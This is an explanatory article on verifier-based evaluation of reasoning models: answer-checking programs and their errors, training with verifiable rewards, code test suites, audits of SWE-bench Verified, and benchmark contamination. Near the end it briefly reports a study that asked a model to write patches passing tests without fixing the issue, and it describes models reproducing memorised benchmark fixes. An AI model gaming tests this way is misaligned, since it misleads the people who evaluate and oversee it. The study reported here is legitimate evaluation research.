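# Verifier-based evaluation of reasoning models: how checkable answers are used to measure progress

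## What is verifier-based evaluation?

Verifier-based evaluation measures what a language model can do by using a program to check whether its answers are correct. The program marks the model's output on each task right or wrong, and the score is the share marked right. The method suits work with a definite result, especially mathematics and programming. Manning's *Common approaches to model evaluation*, an appendix to a textbook on reasoning models, lists it as one of four common methods, alongside multiple-choice tests, leaderboards and language models that act as judges.

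### One question from start to finish

Suppose a test asks for the probability of getting more heads than tails in eleven tosses of a fair coin. The reference answer (the answer recorded as correct, also called the key) is 1/2. This can be shown in one line, because eleven tosses cannot split evenly and heads and tails are equally likely to come out ahead. A language model may well write a page instead. It counts the sequences with six heads (462), seven (330) and so on up to eleven, adds them to get 1,024, divides by the 2,048 possible sequences, rechecks the sum, and gives its final answer as 0.5 in a box.

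Nobody reads that page. A program finds the box, copies out what is inside, puts it and the key into a standard form and compares the two. If they match it records a 1, otherwise a 0, and that digit is the verdict. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, write the whole procedure as one function:

E(q, r, a) = ψ(ε(q, r), a)

ε extracts the final answer from the response r to the question q, and ψ returns 1 if that answer is equivalent to the reference answer a and 0 otherwise.

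Whether ψ gives 0.5 a score of 1 depends on how ψ is written. A program that compares 0.5 with the reference answer character by character will reject it. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) explains that the grading rules for MATH, a widely used set of competition problems, treat the two as equal. But checkers can reject other equivalent answers. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four widely used checkers on thousands of rewritten answers that were correct by construction, and one rejected 25.4% of the rewrites in the category for fractions and decimals.

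The coin question contains everything such an evaluation needs: a task, a trusted standard (here the key, 1/2) and a checker that compares the output with the standard. A verifier is an automatic procedure that takes an output and a trusted standard and returns "correct" or "incorrect". Any of the parts can be faulty even when the others are fine. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the GSM8K set of school arithmetic problems, estimates that fewer than 2% of them contain errors that break them, even after careful quality control. So a verdict of "correct" means that the output agrees with the standard under the checker's rules, and such an output is usually but not always right.

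A verifier can check a solution against a puzzle's rules instead of a stored answer. This helps when a puzzle can have several valid solutions, as with Sudoku and 3SAT, a logic puzzle where the solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) checked each solution to both kinds of puzzle this way.

Most models tested today are reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of working before giving an answer. OpenAI's o1 set the pattern. The working helps the model but makes its answer harder to check because, as Chen, Yu and colleagues point out, a long response contains intermediate results, redundant text and sometimes contradictions. The coin solution contains 462, 1,024 and 2,048 as well as the answer, 0.5. If the model added "that is, 1,024 out of 2,048" after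 its answer, a checker that takes the last number would extract 2,048 instead of 0.5.

### Three families of check

Answer comparison, the kind just described, extracts a final answer and compares it with the key. Running code means testing a submitted program with a test suite, a set of small programs that call it and check whether it behaves as expected. In formal proof, the model writes its argument in a computer language, and a proof checker such as Lean checks whether each step follows from the rules of logic.

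The last is the strictest about form. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) describes how Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, either accepts a proof or returns an error. The question of whether 0.5 is close enough to 1/2 therefore doesn't arise in the same way.

Researchers mix these methods freely. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), one set of experiments uses exact string matching for a question-answering benchmark, a mathematics library called Math-Verify for GSM8K and a subset of MATH, and test cases for programming problems. For science and medical questions, a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, receives the question, the answer key and the evaluated model's answer, and replies YES or NO. This model-based checker is still a form of answer comparison because it uses a key, but a language model replaces the hand-written rules. The paper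 calls this "LLM-as-a-Judge", a confusing label because it also covers models that rate an output by their own assessment without a key.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) sort verifiers differently in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error. They group Lean with unit tests as checks that execute something, and put model-based checkers in a separate group. They note that all the groups depend on a trusted key or test.

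### When the verdict is wrong

A verifier can err in two directions, which gives four possible outcomes for any output:

| | The output is correct | The output is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **The verifier accepts it** | true positive | false positive |
| **The verifier rejects it** | false negative | true negative |

Rejecting 0.5 when the key is 1/2 is a false negative. Another checker in Xin's audit allows a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so it accepts 10,001 when the key is 10,000, which is a false positive. A checker can also crash or run out of time and return no verdict, an outcome outside the table. This same checker returned no verdict on 12.7% of the correct rewrites.

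Precision and recall measure a verifier's errors. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured both for three popular rule-based verifiers, which use hand-written rules and algebra software. They tested the verifiers on a strong open reasoning model's answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o labelled which answers were correct, and its labels agreed closely with those of human judges on a sample of 1,000. Precision was above 99%, but recall averaged 86% and fell to 78% on the hardest dataset.

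If 500 of 1,000 answers are correct, a checker with 86% recall accepts 430 of them and rejects the other 70. At 99% precision, it also accepts about four wrong answers. The reported score is therefore 43.4% instead of 50%, and nearly all of the gap comes from differences in notation.

Precision depends on the model as well as on the checker. In this example, the checker accepts four of 500 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 0.8%. If the same checker graded a much weaker model, with only 50 correct answers in 1,000, it would accept 43 correct answers and about eight wrong ones, and precision would drop to roughly 85%. The false positive rate (the share of incorrect outputs the checker accepts) and the false negative rate (the share of correct outputs it rejects) are better measures of the checker itself.

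### The same check in training

A verifier's verdicts can also be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts a question, the verifier marks the attempt, and training makes outputs like those that passed more likely. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name in *Tülu 3*, an openly documented recipe for training language models. Earlier recipes took the reward from a second neural network that predicts which replies people would prefer. *Tülu 3* replaced that network with a function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing for any other. For MATH problems, this function followed the same answer-matching logic as the benchmark score, so a fault in that logic affects both what the model learns and how it is later scored.

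### A short history

Computers were checking formal proofs well before 2020, and by then researchers had built several benchmarks that tested neural networks with theorem-proving software. But someone first had to translate the mathematics into the prover's language, which is slow work. MATH, which Hendrycks and colleagues released in March 2021, avoided this step. It consists of 12,500 high-school competition problems in ordinary mathematical notation, each with a boxed final answer that a program can extract. Models at the time scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 out of 20 on a sample, and a computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics got about 40%.

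Extrapolating from those results, the paper estimated that a model would need around 10^35 parameters to reach 40%, which it called impractical, and concluded that real progress would probably need new algorithms. By late 2024, Qwen 2.5, a model with about seven billion parameters, scored 69.9% in a comparison that Lambert and colleagues published. In 2021, having a model write out its steps before answering lowered its accuracy on MATH, which looks especially odd now.

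HumanEval followed in July 2021, with 164 hand-written Python problems and an average of 7.7 tests for each. Until then, researchers had mostly graded generated code by how closely its text matched a reference solution. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) objected that many different programs can do the same job, and showed that wrong programs often matched the reference solution more closely than working ones did. They instead graded programs by running them against the tests. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and GPT-3 solved none.

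GSM8K, released in October of the same year, contains 8,500 word problems that take between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic. Writing out the steps clearly helped on these problems. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a six-billion-parameter model to give the answer directly instead of writing out the steps first, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. The largest Tülu 3 model later reached 95.5% on GSM8K, which leaves little room to distinguish between good models.

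In October 2023, *SWE-bench* extended the checking of code from single functions to whole projects. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects and used the projects' own tests to check the models' solutions. They chose this approach because a good benchmark has to be hard for current models and have answers that are easy to verify, they explained. Claude 2, the best model they tried, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

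Researchers then began using these checks to train models as well as evaluate them. *Tülu 3* named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in November 2024, though Lambert and colleagues credit earlier work that used answer matching to train models in mathematics. The method became famous two months later with *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which described R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, with no human-written solutions to imitate at that stage. Its reward came from test cases for code, rules that checked boxed answers, and a small check on format. During training, its single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition exam with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. According to Gupta and Joshi, most open reasoning models now rely on rewards of this kind.

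### Two meanings of "verifier"

The GSM8K paper by Cobbe and colleagues has the word "verifier" in its title but uses it in a different sense, for a neural network that predicts whether a solution reaches the correct final answer. To train the network, they had a language model write 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. On a new problem, the language model again writes 100 solutions, and the system submits the one the network rates most likely to be correct. This improved results about as much as making the language model thirty times larger.

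So the paper contains a verifier in both senses. The ranking network has no answer key for the test problems, so it can only estimate whether a solution is correct. A separate program compares final answers with the key, both to label the network's training data and to grade the system's submissions. Verifier-based evaluation is named after this program, which measures the system, while the network is part of the system being tested. Confusing the two can make a result look far more reliable than it is, because a network of this sort can rate wrong solutions highly. When Cobbe and colleagues had their network choose among more than about 400 candidates, performance began to fall, which they attributed to the growing risk of finding such solutions.

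The older sense of "verifier" is still in use. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) presents an "LLM-based verifier" that looks for mistakes in proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, which Lean cannot check. In the study by Lu and colleagues, a verifier is a language model that sees a problem and a proposed answer, without the answer key, and judges whether the answer is correct. They measured how often those judgments were right with the other kind of verifier, which for most of their benchmarks was exact matching against the recorded answer.

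## How does a program decide whether a written answer is correct?

A rule-based checker extracts an answer, cleans up its formatting and compares it with the answer key. Each step can fail, often for reasons that have little to do with mathematics.

### Inside a rule-based checker

A test's instructions usually tell the model to put its final answer inside \boxed{}, a command in LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for mathematics. The checker takes whatever is inside the last box. Some checkers instead look for a phrase such as "The answer is" and copy what follows. If the response contains neither, the checker has nothing to compare.

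Next the checker normalises the text by removing spaces, dollar signs and other typesetting marks, and replacing variants of a command with one standard form. For example, LaTeX has separate commands for ordinary and large fractions, but 1/2 means the same in both.

Then it compares the two answers. One of the four checkers that Xin audited runs three tests, from the cheapest to the most expensive, and accepts the answer as soon as it passes one:

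1. Are the two strings identical?
2. If both are numbers, do they differ by no more than 0.01%?
3. Does SymPy, a Python library for algebra, find the two expressions equal?

For the last test, the checker usually subtracts one expression from the other and determines whether the difference simplifies to zero. For example, x(x + 1) and x² + x are different strings and neither is a number, but x(x + 1) − (x² + x) simplifies to 0, so the checker accepts the answer.

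Sometimes the software cannot parse the text, or the simplification takes too long. Xin gave each comparison five seconds and recorded crashes and timeouts separately from rejections. A benchmark that counts only accepted answers does not separate them, so a model loses a mark when its correct answer crashes the parser.

Suppose the key is 1/2, and four models answer "0.5", "12/24", "1/2." and "50%". The number test should accept the first two, since 1/2 and 12/24 both come to 0.5 when the checker divides. The third passes if normalising removes the full stop. Otherwise it goes to a parser that may not be able to read it. "50%" passes only if someone has written a rule for percent signs.

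Real checkers are less predictable. Xin ran rewrites like these through the three-test checker, the DeepSeek-Math project's string normaliser, and two configurations of Math-Verify, a popular library. The default configuration looks for LaTeX, and the other looks for plain expressions.

| Rewrite of a correct answer | Math-Verify, LaTeX | Math-Verify, plain | String normaliser | Three-test checker |
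|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra punctuation or spacing ("1/2.") | rejects 37.2% | rejects 50.0% | rejects 4.4% | no verdict on 4.4% |
| Unreduced fraction ("12/24") | accepts all | rejects all | rejects all | no verdict on any |
| Percent sign ("50%") | accepts all | rejects all | rejects all | not reported |

The percent row is based on only 20 cases, but the row for unreduced fractions is based on 2,062. The three-test checker should have handled these fractions by division, but its parser failed on every one. Even an answer like "0.5" can be rejected. The plain configuration of Math-Verify rejected 19.1% of the rewrites in the category for fractions and decimals.

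### Why 10,001 passes for 10,000

The number test needs some tolerance, because a model may write 1/3 as 0.33333. The three-test checker measures the gap relative to the size of the answer:

|candidate − key| / |key| ≤ 0.0001

If a program allows a relative gap of at most 0.0001 between the answer and the key, then for a key of 1/3, an answer of 0.33333 passes with a gap of 0.00001, but 0.333 fails with a gap of 0.001. If the key is 10,000, an answer of 10,001 has a gap of 0.0001, which is just within the limit. If the key is 1,000, an answer of 1,001 has a gap of 0.001, which is ten times the limit.

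Xin confirmed this pattern with 1,287 answers that were off by one. The checker rejected all of them when the key was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or more, so its average false positive rate of 16.0% describes neither group. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer.

A rule that accepts any number within 0.01% of the key can't accept a neighbouring whole number on the AIME exam, where answers are whole numbers below 1,000. But it is a poor rule for counting problems with large answers, where being off by one is a common mistake. If the key is one million, the rule accepts anything within 100 on either side.

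### Four checkers, 307,420 verdicts

These results come from a larger audit. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic and the rest from GSM8K, MATH and another mathematics collection. Many of the rewrites cannot change an answer's meaning, so any rejection is an error, and nobody needs to judge it by hand. Others, such as the off-by-one answers, do change the meaning and should be rejected. The four checkers returned 307,420 results.

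Math-Verify's plain configuration accepted 53.8% of the meaning-preserving rewrites, its LaTeX configuration 79.9%, the three-test checker 87.3% and the string normaliser 95.2%. Each percentage covers only the kinds of answer that the checker's developers meant it to handle, so Xin's description of the results as a spread on identical inputs isn't quite right. A fairer comparison uses the 31,266 pairs that both Math-Verify configurations judged. The two configurations disagreed on 49.9% of them. Some of those pairs contain notation that the plain configuration was never meant to read, but papers rarely report which configuration they used, so readers usually can't tell which configuration's errors are in the score.

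The two checkers with the highest acceptance fail in different ways. The string normaliser always returned a verdict but wrongly rejected 4.8% of the rewrites, so it needs more rules about what counts as equal. The three-test checker needs a better parser, because it accepted every correct rewrite it could judge but returned no verdict on the rest.

Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures in Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration and 74.1% in the plain one. This is encouraging because removing a full stop is much easier than extending the mathematics a program can handle. Hugging Face, the company behind Math-Verify, had earlier estimated that one evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers, and attributed the failures to the difficulty of parsing LaTeX.

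The 93.0% is partly a result of the audit's design, though. About half of the meaning-preserving rewrites were changes to whitespace or punctuation, so that category was always likely to account for many of the failures. The rejection rate within each category is more informative, and by that measure the LaTeX configuration did just as badly on sets, rejecting 37.5% of them. The audit also doesn't show how many marks real models lose, because real models don't produce these variants at the rates Xin tested.

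### Correct answers among the rejected

Estimating how many correct answers a checker rejects requires real model output. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times. Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, rejected 226,000 of the properly boxed answers. Two language models compared each rejected answer with the answer key, and both judged 87,000 (38.5%) to be correct. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake.

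The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct, though the paper's abstract wrongly applies it to all of the model's responses. The false negative rate must be much lower. Four answers to each of 250,000 problems make about a million, so if Prime Verifier accepted most of the others, it rejected roughly one correct answer in ten. The average recall of 86% that Huang and colleagues measured implies a similar rate. The true rate could be somewhat higher, because the count left out correct answers that either language model failed to recognise.

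The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the key. Formatting came second, then differences in notation, such as the interval (2, 5) where the key has 2 < x < 5. Xu and colleagues sorted the errors into 31 subcategories, which gives some idea of how many rules a programmer would have to write. Their remedy, also called TinyV, is a small language model that rechecks answers the rules have rejected.

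### Language models as checkers

A model-based checker can match "one hundred" with 100, cope with a missing bracket in the LaTeX, and recognise a rearranged equation. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a physics problem where the answer key is y = (2/3)x − 20/3 and the model wrote x = (3/2)y + 10, which describes the same line.

It also helps if the program reads the question, because whether two answers are equivalent can depend on what was asked. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *CompassVerifier* that an equivalent but unsimplified answer is wrong in an exercise on simplifying expressions. So 12/24 should fail if the question asks for lowest terms. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) give another example in *AutoVerifier*: 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π are different answers in an exact calculation but may be the same in an applied problem that expects rounding.

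xVerify, which Chen and colleagues released in April 2025, is a family of language models that they trained for this job on about 43,000 examples. GPT-4o labelled the original responses twice, and people checked the difficult mathematics and any response on which the two labels differed. On the paper's main test set, the smallest version, with half a billion parameters, gave the right verdict 96.9% of the time. The best rule-based framework managed 79.6%. Some of that gap comes from using tools outside their field: Math-Verify scored 65.9% overall but 86.7% on the mathematics questions.

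Accuracy can also make a checker look better than it is. On mathematics from unfamiliar datasets, the smallest xVerify model judged 91.9% of answers correctly. UltraEval, a rule-based framework, judged 78.4% of the same answers correctly while recognising hardly any of the correct ones, because most of the answers were wrong and it rejected nearly everything. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and give no credit for correct rejections, were much further apart, at 80.0% for xVerify and 13.6% for UltraEval.

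Liu and colleagues built a harder test called VerifierBench. They started from 1.3 million responses, removed those on which a few ordinary language models agreed, and had people label the cases that remained in dispute. On its mathematics questions, the eight-billion-parameter xVerify was right only 64.3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 66.6%. The largest version of their own checker, CompassVerifier, reached 84.1%, though its training included examples from the same process.

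VerifierBench adds a third label, "invalid", for responses that are incomplete, repetitive or refusals, and for faulty questions. These make up about 7% of the set. A checker with only two verdicts has to mark them wrong, even though a response cut off by a length limit gives little evidence of whether the model could have solved the problem.

### Two benchmarks called VerifyBench

Two unrelated benchmarks for testing verifiers share the name VerifyBench. One, *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, May 2025), pairs each of 1,000 questions with one correct and one incorrect response, so guessing would score 50%. An extra set, VerifyBench-Hard, has 1,000 responses on which five strong language models split three to two. People labelled both sets. The table shows how often several checkers gave the right verdict on these two sets and on VerifierBench.

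| Checker | VerifyBench (Yan and colleagues) | VerifyBench-Hard | VerifierBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string match | 50.6% | 70.8% | 61.5% |
| Math-Verify | 67.0% | 76.0% | 59.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% | 76.4% |
| xVerify, 8 billion parameters | 92.0% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| CompassVerifier, 32 billion parameters | 92.6% | 87.9% | 90.8% |
| AutoVerifier | 96.8% | 92.4% | 93.1% |

The makeup of the hard set helps explain why Math-Verify beats GPT-4o on it. Of the 1,000 responses, 709 are incorrect, so a program that rejected everything would score 70.9%, and exact string matching does almost that. Yan and colleagues also chose these responses because language models disagreed about them, which puts language models at a disadvantage. On the balanced set, Math-Verify was right on 85.6% of numerical answers but only 51.6% of answers in words, barely better than chance.

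Model-based checkers also make mistakes. Yan and colleagues found that these checkers often rejected correct values listed in a different order from the answer key, and correct expressions that had not been simplified. The checkers also depend heavily on the answer key. Without it, the accuracy of one good checker, Qwen3-32B, fell from 95.8% to 78.9%.

The VerifyBench from Li and colleagues, released two months later, contains 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, each with one long response from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. On mathematics, the stricter checker xVerify, which has eight billion parameters, classified 81.6% of responses correctly but accepted only 55.8% of the correct answers. The more lenient Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model with no special training in checking answers, accepted 92.0% of them. Its overall accuracy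 was lower, at 78.2%, so it must have accepted many more wrong answers.

A checker's results also depend on how long a reply it can write. The figures above come from runs that limited the checker to a few words. When Li and colleagues let Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write a longer reply before its verdict, its accuracy on mathematics hardly changed, at 77.9%, but the share of correct answers it accepted fell to 47.5%. Accuracy alone would not have shown this shift from lenient to strict, which could have greatly changed a benchmark score based on the model's verdicts.

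AutoVerifier combines both approaches. Zhao and colleagues used 5,000 examples to find errors that their checker kept making, then used small pieces of code to handle the clear-cut ones. Each piece of code accepts, rejects or abstains, and a language model judges the answer if they all abstain. The researchers kept a new piece of code only if it introduced no new errors on the examples used for construction. The average score across four benchmarks rose modestly, from 91.0% for the same language model with a standard prompt to 93.1% for AutoVerifier. The code also reduced calls to the model by about a third, and a person can read and edit it, which isn't possible with a model's judgement.

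### When the answer is a formula

Most benchmarks avoid these difficulties by asking for a number or a choice from a list. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) argues that such formats can overstate what models can do. The researchers collected problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions, and tested some of these both with and without multiple-choice options. OpenAI's o3 scored 69.1% with the options and 57.2% without them. Some drop is natural, since writing out an answer is harder than picking one, but the researchers also saw a model work backwards from the options instead of deriving the result.

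Rule-based checkers struggle with answers of this kind. In one of the paper's examples, the answer key is −4ni and the model wrote −4in. The two are equal, but the key sets the i in upright type and SymPy didn't match them. In another, the key begins with the words "The generating function is" and uses n where the model's formula uses m.

Aggarwal and colleagues therefore used o3 as their checker. To test it, they sampled 200 answers on which o3 and Math-Verify disagreed, 100 that only o3 marked correct and 100 that only Math-Verify did, and asked people to judge them. On the 168 where two annotators agreed, o3 was right 94.05% of the time and Math-Verify 5.95%. Because the sample excluded answers on which the two checkers agreed, 5.95% is not Math-Verify's overall accuracy.

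The published precision and recall imply that Math-Verify wrongly rejected 70 answers in this sample and wrongly accepted 88. The sample therefore shows that rule-based checkers can accept wrong answers when the answers are formulas, though it can't show how often. Their reputation for almost never doing so is based mostly on simpler answers.

General-purpose models did better than specialised ones on these cases. Qwen3-4B's verdicts matched human judgments 92.3% of the time, slightly more often than those of the 32-billion-parameter CompassVerifier. The smallest CompassVerifier accepted only 65.3% of the correct answers.

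Even a good model can be inconsistent. When Aggarwal and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to group equivalent answers while building a training set, it sometimes marked answer A as equivalent to B and B as equivalent to C, but A as different from C. They had to add a procedure to repair these contradictions.

### When the key is wrong

All of these methods depend on the reference answer being right. If it is wrong, even a perfect checker will reject correct answers and accept any wrong answer that matches it. Such errors are rare in GSM8K, which covers school arithmetic, but far fewer people can check a question at the edge of a research field. A question with a wrong reference answer also looks very hard, because models that solve it get no credit, so selecting questions that the best models get wrong will tend to pick up faulty ones.

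Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very difficult questions across many subjects, is the best-documented case. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) reviewed every question. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately. Several language models also attempted each question eight times, which showed where their answers persistently differed from the answer key. Internal reviewers weighed this evidence and passed 668 questions unchanged.

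Two expert teams independently proposed corrections for questions that looked repairable, and reviewers decided on a final version. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain because the experts disagreed or because resolving them required specialist knowledge or assumptions that the question didn't state.

Some of these 1,143 questions had a fault in their wording, and others only in the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. Not all of the answer keys were therefore wrong. Among the questions that failed the first review, 36.8% of those in mathematics and 38.2% of those in biology and medicine had an invalid answer.

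Zhai and colleagues then ran several leading models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections. GPT-5.2 rose from 33.4% to 43.3%, Gemini 3 Pro from 40.4% to 48.2%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 24.9% to 36.4%. On the questions whose wording or answer the team had changed, GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. The corrections didn't change the ranking of models in the published comparison, but they narrowed the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 15.5 points to 11.8.

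Not all of the increase comes from better keys, since clearer questions are also easier to answer. The reviewers could also see where models disagreed with the key, which may have biased the corrections towards the models' answers, although experts made the final decisions. The models had been much too confident on the faulty questions, and the gap between their confidence and their results shrank sharply after the corrections, which suggests that the faults were real. It therefore makes sense to check the key when several models are confident in answers that it marks wrong.

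Some corrections are debatable. One involved a question about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model would accept the draft if both were the same model. The original answer key was "less than 1", because different routines on a graphics chip round numbers slightly differently. The revised key is exactly 1, which is correct for the algorithm in theory, though an engineer might still prefer the original because of how the algorithm runs in practice.

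## What does it show when code passes its tests?

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and checks the results, which avoids most of the notation problems that arise with answer checkers. But a function usually has far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so a pass shows only that the program was right on the ones tried.

Take a function that should return the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. This is a HumanEval problem, and ChatGPT's attempt at it worked much like this:

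```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The second line already produces the correct sorted list. The third line turns that list back into a set, which can lose the order because Python sets have no guaranteed order. ChatGPT's function still passed every HumanEval test for the problem, including the first three below.

| Lists | Correct result | The function's result |
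|---|---|---|
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [] | [] | [] |
| [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] |
| [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1] | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] |

The code passed by luck, because of how Python orders small sets. The standard version of Python keeps a small set in eight slots and places each whole number by its remainder after division by eight. Numbers from 0 to 7 therefore come out in order, but 8 goes into slot 0, ahead of the rest. None of the first three answers contains an 8.

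The fourth test comes from *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023), which introduced EvalPlus, a tool that writes extra tests. ChatGPT generates some difficult inputs, and EvalPlus makes many more by changing them slightly, such as by adding one to a number or dropping an item from a list. It discards inputs that the function isn't meant to handle. EvalPlus then runs a trusted solution on the same inputs and compares its results with those of the code being tested, so nobody has to work out the right results by hand.

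The added tests raised HumanEval's average from 9.6 tests per problem, by the team's count, to 764.1. Across 26 models, the largest drop in pass rate was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests but beat it on the new ones. The team then cut the suite to about 16 tests per problem and kept most of its ability to catch errors, so the choice of tests mattered more than the number.

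Those models are long out of date, but the method still has the same weakness. It needs a trusted solution, and Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of HumanEval's own solutions were wrong.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Each SWE-bench task starts from an issue, a bug report or feature request that the developers of a real project have already dealt with. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model hasn't seen:

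- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once someone has resolved the issue.
- Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the old code and should go on passing, which shows that the patch hasn't broken anything else they cover.

A single failure in either group means that the task counts as unsolved.

The fail-to-pass tests come from the developers' pull request, the set of changes that resolved the issue. The developers wrote them to check one particular fix, and they knew how that fix worked. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a project to strengthen these tests, calls them necessary but insufficient, meaning that a correct patch must pass but a passing patch may be wrong. But passing isn't always necessary, because a correct patch that solves the problem in another way can fail.

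OpenAI tried to remove the unfair tasks in 2024. Software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three developers on each, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. *RoboBugBench* (2026) reports that the reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for unfair tests. It also points out that they checked only whether the tests reject good patches, not whether the tests accept bad ones.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

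By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months before. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of whether the remaining failures were due to the models. The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they found. Of the 138 tasks, 59.4% had serious flaws.

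| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on particular details of implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour that the description never mentions | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

An example of the first flaw comes from pylint, a tool that inspects Python code. The issue is a request for pylint's diagrams to show the types that programmers write into their functions. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name, but that name never appears in the issue. A patch can therefore meet every requirement in the issue and still fail, because the tests crash on the import before they check anything.

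The second flaw appears in a task from SymPy, the algebra library. The original pull request fixed three bugs in one function. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks that the auditors chose because a strong model struggled with them. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full benchmark of 500. That is a minimum, since nobody audited the other 362. But o3 solved those consistently, so few of them can have tests that reject nearly every correct patch. They could still have tests that accept wrong patches, which this audit didn't count. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

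If all 82 tasks were truly impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. But Anthropic's Mythos 5 reached 95.5% by June 2026, according to a table from R&D World (2026). Even if every task it failed was one of the 82, it must have passed around 60 of them. Perhaps some of the flaws were milder than the engineers thought, or the model guessed well what the developers would have done. It may also have memorized their fixes.

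### Fixes the models had seen before

Test questions or their answers can end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. SWE-bench is highly vulnerable to contamination because its projects are public and popular, and every fix is on the web. OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had thought almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django, a web framework, added this parameter around version 4.1.

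OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about every task, over 15 turns, to draw out anything they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced some fixes or descriptions. Claude reproduced a comment from the code word for word. Gemini, given only a task's ID number, reproduced the fix, including the line numbers.

This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but weaker evidence about how much this raised their scores. OpenAI published striking examples but no count of memorised tasks. Some of the fixes are also tiny. Gemini's replaced a `$` with `\Z` on two lines, which a good programmer might write without having seen the original. A later experiment shows how hard it is to tell memorised fixes from independently written ones. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a model for patches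 that would pass the tests without solving the issue, and didn't show it the real fix. Of the 91 patches that passed, 28 were the real fix anyway. The model may have remembered those fixes, or the real fix may have been the shortest way to pass.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

### SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI had designed *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) to avoid both problems. It contains 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and 731 of them are public. The public tasks come from projects under copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. The team expected these licences to keep the code out of companies' training data. Another 276 tasks come from start-ups' private code. Each task comes with a list of requirements and, where relevant, the names of the functions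 that the tests call, to prevent failures like the one over `get_annotation`. The tasks are also larger, with reference patches that average 107 lines across four files. GPT-5 scored highest on the public tasks, at 23.3%.

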